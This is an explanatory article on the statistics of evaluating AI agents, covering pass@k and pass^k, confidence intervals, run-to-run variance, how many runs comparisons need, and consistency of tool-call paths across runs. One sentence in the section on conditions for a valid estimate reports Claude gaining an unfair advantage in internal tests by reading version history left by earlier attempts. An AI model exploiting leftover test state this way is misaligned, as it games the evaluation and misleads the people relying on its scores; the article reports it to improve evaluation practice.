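As k grows, pass^k falls toward the share of tasks that the agent never fails, and pass@k rises toward the share that it can complete at all. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the two measures as approaching 0% and 100% by k = 10, but this holds only if the tasks have similar, middling success rates. In the desktop tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 36% on pass^10 and 78% on pass@10.

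### Choosing between the two measures

The choice of measure depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Measuring pass@k makes sense when failed attempts do no harm and someone can reliably recognize a correct result. For example, a programmer with good tests can generate ten versions of a function, keep one that passes and delete the rest.

Pass@k overstates what the user gets when there is no way to check which attempt is correct. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each. Generating 100 programs per problem and picking one that passed the tests raised this to 77.5%. Picking the one with the highest average token probability, without using the tests, raised it to only 44.5%. Most of the benefit of 100 attempts therefore depended on having the tests.

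pass^k is the better measure when every attempt counts. The expense workflow posts a payment in step 4, so a correct second attempt doesn't undo a wrong first one. Customer service is similar because each customer sees only one conversation. Jarmak suggests choosing k according to the cost of one failure in production, the variation in a pilot test and the budget for each release.

The best sampling settings can also depend on the number of attempts allowed. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that pass@1 was highest at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@100 at 0.8, because the higher temperature produces more varied programs, which are more likely to include a correct one. A pass@100 measured at 0.8 therefore doesn't describe how the model performs for a user who runs it at 0.2.

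### The uncertainty in one task's success rate

A success rate estimated from ten runs is imprecise, and a confidence interval shows how imprecise. If the experiment were repeated many times, the procedure for a 95% interval would produce a range containing the true p at least roughly 95% of the time. The textbook interval is p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, where p̂ = c/m is the observed rate and the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/m). It works poorly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. For nine successes in ten runs, its upper limit is 1.09, which is impossible for a probability. For ten in ten, the interval shrinks to the single point 1, even though an agent that sometimes fails can succeed ten times in a row.

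The Wilson interval fixes this by computing the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate. It keeps every p for which the observed rate lies within z standard errors, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2m ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m).

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If c runs succeed, its lower limit is the success rate p at which c or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the p at which c or fewer would have that chance.

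| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 10 | 0.19–0.81 | 0.24–0.76 | 0.19–0.81 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.71–1.09 | 0.60–0.98 | 0.55–1.00 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00–1.00 | 0.72–1.00 | 0.69–1.00 |
| 76 of 100 | 0.68–0.84 | 0.67–0.83 | 0.66–0.84 |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared interval methods on simulated test results with known success rates. Even with 100 results, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. For ten successes in ten runs, the Bayesian interval runs from 0.72 to 0.998, almost the same as Wilson's. They simulated benchmarks with many questions, but the calculation is the same for repeated runs of one task.

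Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide for ordinary use. However, it is guaranteed to contain the true p at least 95% of the time, for any p and any number of runs, whereas the Wilson interval's coverage can fall slightly below 95% for some values of p. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies the reliability of control policies trained by reinforcement learning, uses Clopper–Pearson for this reason.

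The choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals can decide whether an agent is released. *AgentAssay* (2026), a tool for testing agents after changes, passes an agent if the lower limit of the confidence interval for its success rate reaches a required rate. The proof that this rule controls false passes uses Clopper–Pearson, but the tool uses Wilson. If the required rate is 70% and an agent succeeds in all ten runs, it passes with Wilson's lower limit of 0.72 but fails with Clopper–Pearson's 0.69. An agent with a true rate of exactly 70% has a 2.8% chance of ten straight successes, slightly more than the 2.5% that one side of a 95% interval should allow.

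Published studies often use ten runs per task. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tested automatically generated robot policies, ran each method ten times on each task and gave the Wilson interval for every possible number of successes. For eight successes, the interval is 0.49 to 0.94.

Pooling runs from different tasks doesn't solve the problem. The five tasks above produced 25 successes in 50 runs, for which the Wilson interval is 0.37 to 0.63. This interval is too wide for the success rate on those five tasks, because results on A and E barely varied, and far too narrow for the success rate on other tasks of the same kind, because the agent has attempted only five. *LEAF* (2026), a robotics benchmark with three variants of each of 40 tasks, reports Wilson intervals over all 120 variants and acknowledges that they ignore the dependence between variants of a task. To compare models,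 it uses a test that keeps the variants of each task together.

### When no run fails

Suppose the expense workflow succeeds in 30 runs out of 30. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is p^30, which is 5% at p = 0.905 and smaller at any lower rate. The engineer can say with 95% confidence that the workflow succeeds at least 90.5% of the time. This is a one-sided bound, because with no failures only the lower limit needs estimating. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, which gives a lower limit of 88%.

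In general, n successes without a failure support a success rate of 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 1 − 3/n. Each additional nine of reliability takes about ten times as many runs:

| Success rate to show, at one-sided 95% confidence | Runs needed without a failure |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Thirty runs without a failure are weak evidence that a workflow will be reliable over thousands of claims. Its true failure rate could still be nearly one in ten, and at one in ten it would get through ten claims without a mistake only 35% of the time.

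The engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance, because almost any workflow would eventually produce 299 clean runs in a row if the count restarted after each failure. A plan can allow for failures, but showing a 99% success rate with one failure takes 473 runs instead of 299.

The same calculation applies to a task that the agent never completes. If the agent fails all ten runs, the upper limit on its success rate is 26% at one-sided 95% confidence, so task E in the example may be hard but not impossible. If it fails all 100 of 100 runs, the limit is about 3%. When a current model fails every one of many attempts, Anthropic advises developers to check the task and its scoring first, because the usual cause is a broken task.

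### Conditions for a valid estimate

These formulas assume that the runs are independent and have the same p. If every pair of n runs has a correlation of r, the runs estimate the average as precisely as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent runs would. With r = 0.1, thirty runs are equivalent to about eight independent ones. A hundred runs on a deterministic server with the same seed and the same tool results are equivalent to one. Forks of a single run are also dependent, because they share a prefix.

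Leftover state is a common cause of correlation between runs. If one run fills the disk, the following runs may all fail. Leftover state can also help the agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous attempts. Each run should therefore start from a clean copy of the environment. Jarmak warns that even then, shared caches and incidents at the model's provider can make runs succeed or fail together.

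The count has to include every attempt. Suppose the scaffold detects each failed dinner claim, restarts it once and logs only the last attempt. The recorded success rate rises from 76% to 94%, but the 94% is pass@2 mislabelled as pass@1. If the deployed system will retry in the same way, the engineer can count both attempts as one run and measure the combined result, including any harm from the failed first attempt.

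Leaving out crashed runs can also distort the success rate. If 6 of the 100 runs crash and 76 succeed, excluding the crashes raises the rate from 76% to 81%. This would be fair if crashes were random, but they often aren't. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under different limits on memory and processing power. Tripling the limits cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but left the success rate statistically unchanged, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Excluding them would have made the agent look better than it was. Removing the limits raised success by almost four more percentage points, partly because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. The resource limits are therefore among the conditions to report, along with the number of crashes.

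The scorer must also give the same verdict on the same result, which an engineer can check by scoring stored results twice. Small scorer error rates matter more as k grows. If a scorer wrongly rejects 2% of correct results, a perfect agent has a pass^10 of 82%. If it wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect results, an agent that never succeeds has a pass@100 of 87%. A release test that requires five successes on each of ten tasks needs 50 passing verdicts, so a 2% false rejection rate would block a perfect agent 64% of the time.

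A scorer can also give the same wrong result every time, and more runs won't reveal the error. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results. Anthropic found that the scoring rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous and that some tasks had random results no one could reproduce exactly. After corrections, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. In *τ-bench*, Yao and colleagues read 40 failed runs and traced four to mistakes or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions. Their scorer checks the final database and looks for required facts in the agent's replies, so it may also wrongly pass an agent that returned an item without first asking the customer to confirm, which the policy forbids.

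Finally, the model and the rest of the system must stay the same throughout. If a provider updates the model halfway through 100 runs, and the success rate falls from 90% to 62%, the combined rate of 76% is not accurate for either version. Finishing all the runs in an hour reduces this risk but ties the result to the state of the service at that time. Anthropic has seen success rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times do, although it has not measured the effect formally. It recommends spreading runs over several days. An engineer who does so should record the model version with every run and compare results across days before combining them.

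## How much scores move between runs, and how many runs a comparison needs

Developers often compare agents by running each one once per task and reporting the share of tasks it completes. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much this score varies between runs of the same agent. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and uses automated tests to check the agent's fixes. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training on coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, at both the model's recommended temperature and zero. They ran each of these twelve configurations through the benchmark ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories.

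The table gives the average score over ten passes, with the standard deviation between passes, in percentage points, in brackets.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
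| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Within each configuration, the best and worst passes were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. A developer who ran Qwen3-32B once in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature could have reported a score anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. A two- or three-point improvement between single passes may therefore be chance.

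Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six pairs and rose in the other four. A standard deviation estimated from ten passes is typically off by about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance. But DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at temperature zero in one scaffold and 15 points lower in the other, while Devstral-2's scores hardly changed.

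Retries would help some of these agents considerably. In R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks in a single run (pass@1), 52.9% in at least one of five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 points, which Devstral-2 achieved in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. In their introduction, they call this figure the largest distance between best-case and worst-case performance, but in their data DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 are 37.4 points apart.

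### How early runs diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs token by token, counting from the end of the shared prompt. In nano-agent at the recommended temperatures, the median first difference was at token 5 for DeepSWE-preview and token 9 for Qwen3-32B. At temperature zero, it was at tokens 56 and 32, respectively. Even then, the runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory, so the difference could grow over almost the whole task.

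In one task, the agent had to add a method to Paginator, a class in the Django web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, whose path it had guessed correctly, while the second searched the whole directory. The first run inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and failed. The second examined the code more closely and succeeded.

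This pair of runs does not prove that token 94 decided the outcome. The first run had found the right file and could still have put the method in the right place, so a later token may have mattered more. Bjarnason and colleagues expect early differences to cause more variation on longer tasks, but they did not measure how variation changes with task length.

### The spread to expect from chance

Chance alone would produce spreads of about this size between independent runs. If an agent completes a task with probability p, the result of one run has a variance of p(1 − p). If W is the average of this variance over the benchmark's N tasks, the score from one pass has a standard deviation of √(W/N). With 500 tasks and W = 0.10, this is 1.4 points. The highest and lowest of ten normally distributed scores are typically about three standard deviations apart, which is 4.4 points here.

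Two runs of the same task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so W = 0.10 means two passes disagree on about 100 of the 500 tasks. Each disagreement is equally likely to favor either pass. The gap between the two scores therefore behaves like the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 coin flips, with a standard deviation of 10 tasks, or 2 percentage points.

Tasks that the agent always completes or always fails add nothing to the spread between runs. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of completing each task, the standard deviation of its score would be 2.1 points. The observed standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to a W of about 0.11.

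Engineers can estimate W from how often repeated runs of the same task disagree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that this is much more precise than comparing a few overall scores. In a simulation of 100 questions with five answers each, using the results for each question made the estimate of run-to-run variance about 500 times less variable.

### Calculating the number of runs

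Suppose two systems each make m passes through a benchmark, and each system's score has a standard deviation of σ between passes. The difference between their average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/m). A test at the usual 5% level finds a difference if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed value falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. Setting Δ = (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/m) and solving for m gives

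m = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ².

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their data:

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 8 runs per task | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs for an 80% chance of detection (the power of the test) and 15 for a 95% chance. A benchmark with 100 similar tasks would need five times as many runs per task as one with 500, because σ² is W/N, where N is the number of tasks.

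The smallest numbers in the table are too low if the engineer has to estimate σ from the same few scores. With two passes per system, a t-test requires a gap of 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. Estimating W from the results for each task largely avoids this problem.

Jarmak describes a comparison in which one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054. The whole lead came from one task, on which the other configuration scored unusually low. After three new runs of each configuration on the five tasks, the lead was 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the two configurations scored the same on the task that had produced the original lead. Jarmak considers three runs a workable minimum. They protect against one odd result but give only a rough estimate of the variance.

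### More runs or more tasks

Nine runs per task can show which system is better on these 500 tasks, but developers usually want to know which is better on similar tasks too. Reruns alone can't answer that question, as Wang shows with two deterministic models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and repeating the test never changes the scores. But on a different 100 questions of the same kind, each score would typically change by about five correct answers.

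Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If each of N tasks gets m runs, the variance of the average score is

B/N + W/(mN),

where B is the variance of the success rates between tasks. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

The five tasks in the previous section, with success rates of 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, have B = 0.164 and W = 0.086. For 500 tasks with the same mix, one run per task gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Ten runs per task reduce it to 1.9 points, and more runs can't bring it below 1.8. If the score only needs to describe those 500 tasks, B no longer contributes, and ten runs per task reduce the standard error from 1.3 points to 0.4.

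It is therefore usually best to spread a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible. In an example by Mustahsan and colleagues, B is five times W and the budget is 400 runs. Four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% smaller than 40 runs on each of ten tasks. One run on each of 400 tasks would nearly halve that error, although some tasks need a second run to estimate W. More runs per task are better when the engineer wants to measure pass^k, has no more tasks, or cares only about a fixed set of tasks, such as the published questions of a driving test.

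Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula for the margin of error that pools all the runs as if they were independent, although they warn against this elsewhere in the paper. They ran GPT-4o 64 times on each of 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. The formula would give an accuracy of 22.7% ± 1.4 points, a margin that is far too narrow. The margin they report is ± 8.7 points, which matches a calculation based on the average score for each question.

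Tasks from the same source also provide less information than the same number of tasks from different sources. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used public results to show that 40 tasks from two of these repositories typically provide as much information as about 26 tasks picked at random. The effect was much larger for math problems built from templates. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates.

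Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so W falls to 0 but B rises to 1/4. The total variance is still 1/4, and more runs can no longer reduce it.

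### What the intraclass correlation measures

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), with every score. The correlation is the share of the variance in single-run results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 if some tasks always succeed and the rest always fail, and 0 if every task has the same success rate, above 0% and below 100%. In the five-task example, it is 0.66.

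They interpret a higher correlation as a sign of a more consistent agent, and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation also rises. But in their own data, the agent with the higher correlation was less consistent between runs. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6% with a correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.63. Their figures imply that W rose from about 0.04 to 0.09, so two runs would disagree on about 9% of the questions for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o was more consistent because it nearly always failed. GPT-5 had a higher correlation because its success rates differed more between questions, which increased B.

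The intraclass correlation therefore measures how well a single run separates tasks that are easy for an agent from tasks that are hard for it. W measures consistency more directly, and Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting it.

Their estimates of the correlation are also too high when each question has few runs. On the hardest questions, the estimate for GPT-4o fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64, and they conclude that complex tasks need at least 32 runs. Much of this fall comes from their formula, which estimates B from the variance of the questions' average results. Those averages still contain run-to-run variation, which adds W/m to the estimate of B. Subtracting W/m would remove this bias, so fewer runs might be enough.

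### Comparing systems on the same tasks

When two systems attempt the same tasks, engineers can subtract one system's result from the other's on each task. A hard task lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. With m runs per task for each system, the variance of the average difference is

(D + W₁/m + W₂/m)/N,

where W₁ and W₂ are the two systems' values of W, and D is the variance between tasks of the difference in their success rates. D is small when both systems find the same tasks hard. Pairing does not cancel the random variation between runs, so it works best together with repeated runs.

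Wang gives figures for HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex. With one run per problem and no pairing, two typical models with accuracy near 50% have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the results or averaging many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that variation between runs usually contributed more to the uncertainty than D did. Repeated runs help most when the systems are very similar, such as two versions of one model. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, between two models that had started training from the same checkpoint, D contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard error as variation between runs did. Averaging results over five successive checkpoints increased the measured difference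 from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

Eventually, the choice of tasks limits the comparison. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference that a paired test can detect with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6. (Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' success rates, but these figures fit a correlation of one third. With 0.5, ten runs would reduce the detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8.)

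The calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues leaves out D because it concerns a fixed set of tasks. If D is 0.04, nine runs per task can still detect a 2-point difference on the 500 tasks themselves, but concluding that one system is better on similar tasks would require a 3.2-point difference. Showing a 2-point difference on similar tasks would take nearly 800 tasks, even with unlimited runs.

With one run per task, engineers can compare two systems using McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that exactly one system completes. Suppose system A alone completes 60 of 500 tasks and system B alone completes 45, so A leads by 3 points. The test statistic is (|60 − 45| − 1)²/(60 + 45) = 1.87, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A reader who has only the overall scores can use Wang's rule of thumb that the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about √(a(1 − a)/N),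 where a is one system's accuracy and N is the number of tasks. For 500 tasks and an accuracy of 50%, a lead below about 4.4 points is not significant.

A paired comparison requires both systems to run the same task under the same conditions. Jarmak rejected a planned comparison because one setup altered the code repository before the agent received it, while the other used the original.

### Small test sets

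These calculations assume that average scores follow a normal distribution, which is reasonable with 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested for normality and found no significant departure in 11 of their 12 configurations, although a test on ten scores can detect only large departures. Many agent benchmarks are much smaller, such as MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated comparisons of two models on small test sets and found that normal approximations gave intervals that were too narrow, whether or not the comparisons were paired. The intervals were also too narrow when questions came in related groups, even after a standard correction for the grouping. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, had the same problem. For paired and grouped data, only Bayesian models that matched the structure of the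 data were accurate.

Bowyer and colleagues gave the Bayesian methods an advantage in their main simulations by drawing the true success rates from the distribution those methods assumed. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as those based on a normal approximation. They accept that normal approximations work on large benchmarks, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and that nobody can say in advance how many tasks the approximation needs. Their model for grouped questions also suits repeated runs of one system if each task is treated as a group.

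Some benchmarks are too small to detect modest differences. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) uses 6/N as the smallest lead that can be significant in an exact paired test with one run per task, where N is the number of tasks. If two equally good systems get different results on exactly five tasks, all five will favor the same system 6.25% of the time, which is too often for significance at the 5% level. With six tasks, the probability is 3.1%. A lead on a 75-task benchmark must therefore be at least 8 percentage points to be significant.

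### Reducing the cost

Repeated runs can be expensive. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a single task in some agent benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours for the 80 passes with their two smaller models, or about 44 GPU-hours per pass. At that rate, nine passes for each of two such systems would take about 800 GPU-hours.

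Engineers can save runs by stopping once the evidence is strong enough, but they need a stricter threshold if they check the results more than once. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, two equally good systems would appear to differ 14% of the time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) uses Pocock's method, which raises the threshold for five checks from 1.96 standard errors to 2.41. The test can end early when the difference is large, but it is slightly less likely to detect a real difference.

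Choosing the best of many agents does not require testing them all in full. Successive halving tests every agent briefly, drops the worse half and tests the rest more. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, it met the target for choosing a SWE-bench agent at 6.55% of the cost of full testing. Rules that stopped testing when the predicted improvement became small did worse. With a budget of 25% of the full cost, one such rule cut spending by 16.1 percentage points but lowered the selection score from 0.756 to 0.614. Such a rule may also stop because the benchmark can't separate the agents, not because it has found the best one.

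*EarlyEval* (2026) reduces the cost of each run by stopping it partway and predicting the result using reference answers and other agents' trajectories. Any errors in these predictions affect the measured success rate the same way scoring errors do.

Engineers looking for serious failures can concentrate their runs on risky tasks. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this on 824 recorded runs of 70 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. Their method chooses each run according to how likely the task is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. With 50 runs, it found 86% of the harm-weighted failures that a perfect choice of runs would have found, compared with 25% when runs were spread evenly across tasks. A plain average of the chosen runs would underestimate the agent's success rate, because the method selects more of the tasks that are likely to fail.

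## How consistent agents are in result, in path and over long tasks

Two successful runs of an agent can differ in the tools they use, the inputs they send to those tools and the amount they cost, and a success rate doesn't measure these differences. Suppose the agent that handles the dinner claim chooses its own tool calls. It might check the policy before paying in one run and pay without checking in the next. Both runs pay €92, but an auditor would accept only the first.

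### What to compare between runs

Khatchadourian distinguishes five levels at which engineers can compare runs. The examples here are for the dinner claim.

| Level | What has to match | A difference it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | The final decision | One run pays in full and another caps the claim |
| Tool set | Which tools the agent used | Only one run looks up the policy |
| Tool sequence | The tools, their order and any repeats | One run looks up the policy twice |
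| Arguments | The sequence and the inputs to each call | One run asks for the client rule and another for the staff rule |
| Results | The sequence, the inputs and what each tool returned | The policy changed between the runs |

Rabanser and colleagues also compare the resources that each run uses, such as money and time.

Among the levels from the tool set down, runs that match at one level also match at those above it, so two runs with the same tool sequence must have the same tool set. The decision is separate, because two runs can reach the same decision through different calls or make the same calls and decide differently.

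The log has to contain enough detail to compare runs. A list of tool names, for example, doesn't show whether two lookups were for the same employee. Engineers also have to choose which differences to ignore. The order of the fields in a request usually doesn't matter, but a different account number does.

### Unanimity and the number of runs

Khatchadourian measures consistency by unanimity, the share of cases on which every run agrees. If each case has k runs with records R₁ to R_k, and φ selects the part of the record to compare, such as the tool sequence, then

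U = (number of cases with φ(R₁) = φ(R₂) = … = φ(R_k)) / (number of cases).

A unanimity of 84% means that all runs agreed on 84% of the cases, but it doesn't measure how much the runs differed on the other 16%.

All runs are less likely to agree as their number rises, even if the agent stays the same. If an agent makes one decision with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, all k runs agree with probability 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The average agreement between pairs of runs doesn't fall in this way, because any two runs of this agent agree 82% of the time, however many runs there are.

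Khatchadourian's study introduces DFAH, a framework for comparing an agent's repeated runs, and covers 2,957 runs on two sets of invented cases. In the compliance task, the agent investigates an alert about a transaction and decides whether to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. In the data task, it examines a faulty record and decides whether to fix, escalate or quarantine it. The table gives the unanimity for some of the models.

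| Task and model | Runs per case | Decision | Tool set | Tool sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance, Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compliance, GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Compliance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% | 59% | 41% |
| Compliance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Data, Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Data, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 94% | 76% | 70% |
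| Data, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Data, Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |

On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 usually reached the same decision across runs but by different paths, and in many cases even the set of tools it used changed. On the compliance task it always used the same set of tools, so only the order or number of calls varied. On three compliance cases, GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order in all eight runs but reached different decisions. The logs did not consistently include the tool calls' arguments and results, so they can't show whether the tools returned different information or the model judged the same information differently.

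The table is a poor guide to which model is most consistent, because the number of runs and the settings differed between models. Qwen and Gemini 2.0 Flash both have a decision unanimity of 94% on the data task, but unanimity required eight matching decisions for Qwen and only three for Gemini. Qwen ran locally with a requested temperature of zero and a fixed seed, while the Claude models ran at Anthropic's default temperature.

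### Whether a different path is a fault

In one of the data cases, a record contained a negative trade price, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided to quarantine it in all three runs. It searched earlier fixes three times in two of the runs and twice in the other, which probably made no difference. But in the run with two searches, it also called the tool that passes a case to a person, which would have given someone work to do in a real company.

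Some evidence links varied paths to wrong results. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks and scored how similar the tool sequences were, with 1 meaning identical. When a model's runs of a task scored at least 0.90, 90.2% of them were correct, compared with 61.2% when they scored lower. The link is partly a result of the scoring method, because a run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, so leaving one out lowered both correctness and similarity. Even so, the correlation was only 0.32, so similarity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in correctness.

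The same study found that 60% of the differences between tool sequences began in the first two steps, and it suggests checking only those steps against a reference run. However, its tasks were short, averaging 1.9 tool calls for the easy ones and 3.0 for the hard ones, so most steps were early ones.

Question difficulty explains some of the link between consistent paths and accuracy, but perhaps not all of it. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found that models followed an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question. Among easy questions, GPT-5, Llama and Gemini, but not Claude, were still 7 to 17 percentage points more accurate on those where their paths varied little.

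There is less evidence of agents that succeed every time while taking materially different actions. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated clinical tasks in which an agent places orders for a patient. In one setting, a Llama model varied its orders in all ten groups of runs that included a success. In eight groups, it passed only some of the runs. In the other two, it passed all five, and only the label on the order changed, not the code that identifies it. The study had no group in which the agent passed every run while changing what it ordered. The paper states that its results show inconsistent failure rather than inconsistent success.

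Developers can train agents to vary less. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) measures how much an agent's next actions differ after identical histories, and uses the measure as a reward in training. The training reduced variation on several benchmarks. But rewarding consistency alone could reinforce a bad path as easily as a good one.

Rabanser and colleagues consider a stable path valuable when auditors need to reproduce the process, but less desirable in open-ended creative work. A sensible test for the expense agent would require exactly one payment, made after the policy lookup, and allow the number and order of the other lookups to vary.

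### Princeton's reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each model five times on each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 τ-bench airline tasks, after excluding 24 airline tasks with errors. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. They publish the results on a website called the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

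Their consistency score is the average of three parts:

- **Outcome.** This is the (2p − 1)² score introduced earlier. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ.
- **Path.** One measure compares how often each type of action occurs. Another counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one. The first two runs of the negative-price case have five calls each and are three changes apart, so their similarity is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.
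- **Resources.** The score is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of the cost, time or other resource divided by its mean, averaged over the types of resource.

An early version of the outcome score contained a mistake. The score was 1 minus a ratio of two variances, and a correction for small samples made this ratio 5/4 whenever the five results disagreed. The score was then negative, and the software replaced it with zero. Every task therefore scored either 1 or 0, so the score showed only whether all five results agreed. Four readers noticed the error, and the final paper uses the corrected formula.

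As of November 2026, the newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 completes 79.5% of the airline tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.829, so two runs of the same task give different results about 11% of the time. Its resource score of 0.840 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17% of the mean. According to Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5*, its accuracy on GAIA is 62.8% and its overall consistency is 0.61, compared with 0.84 on the airline tasks.

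All 15 agents were more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". Part of this gap comes from the measures, because any change in the mix also changes the sequence, but actions can be reordered without changing the mix.

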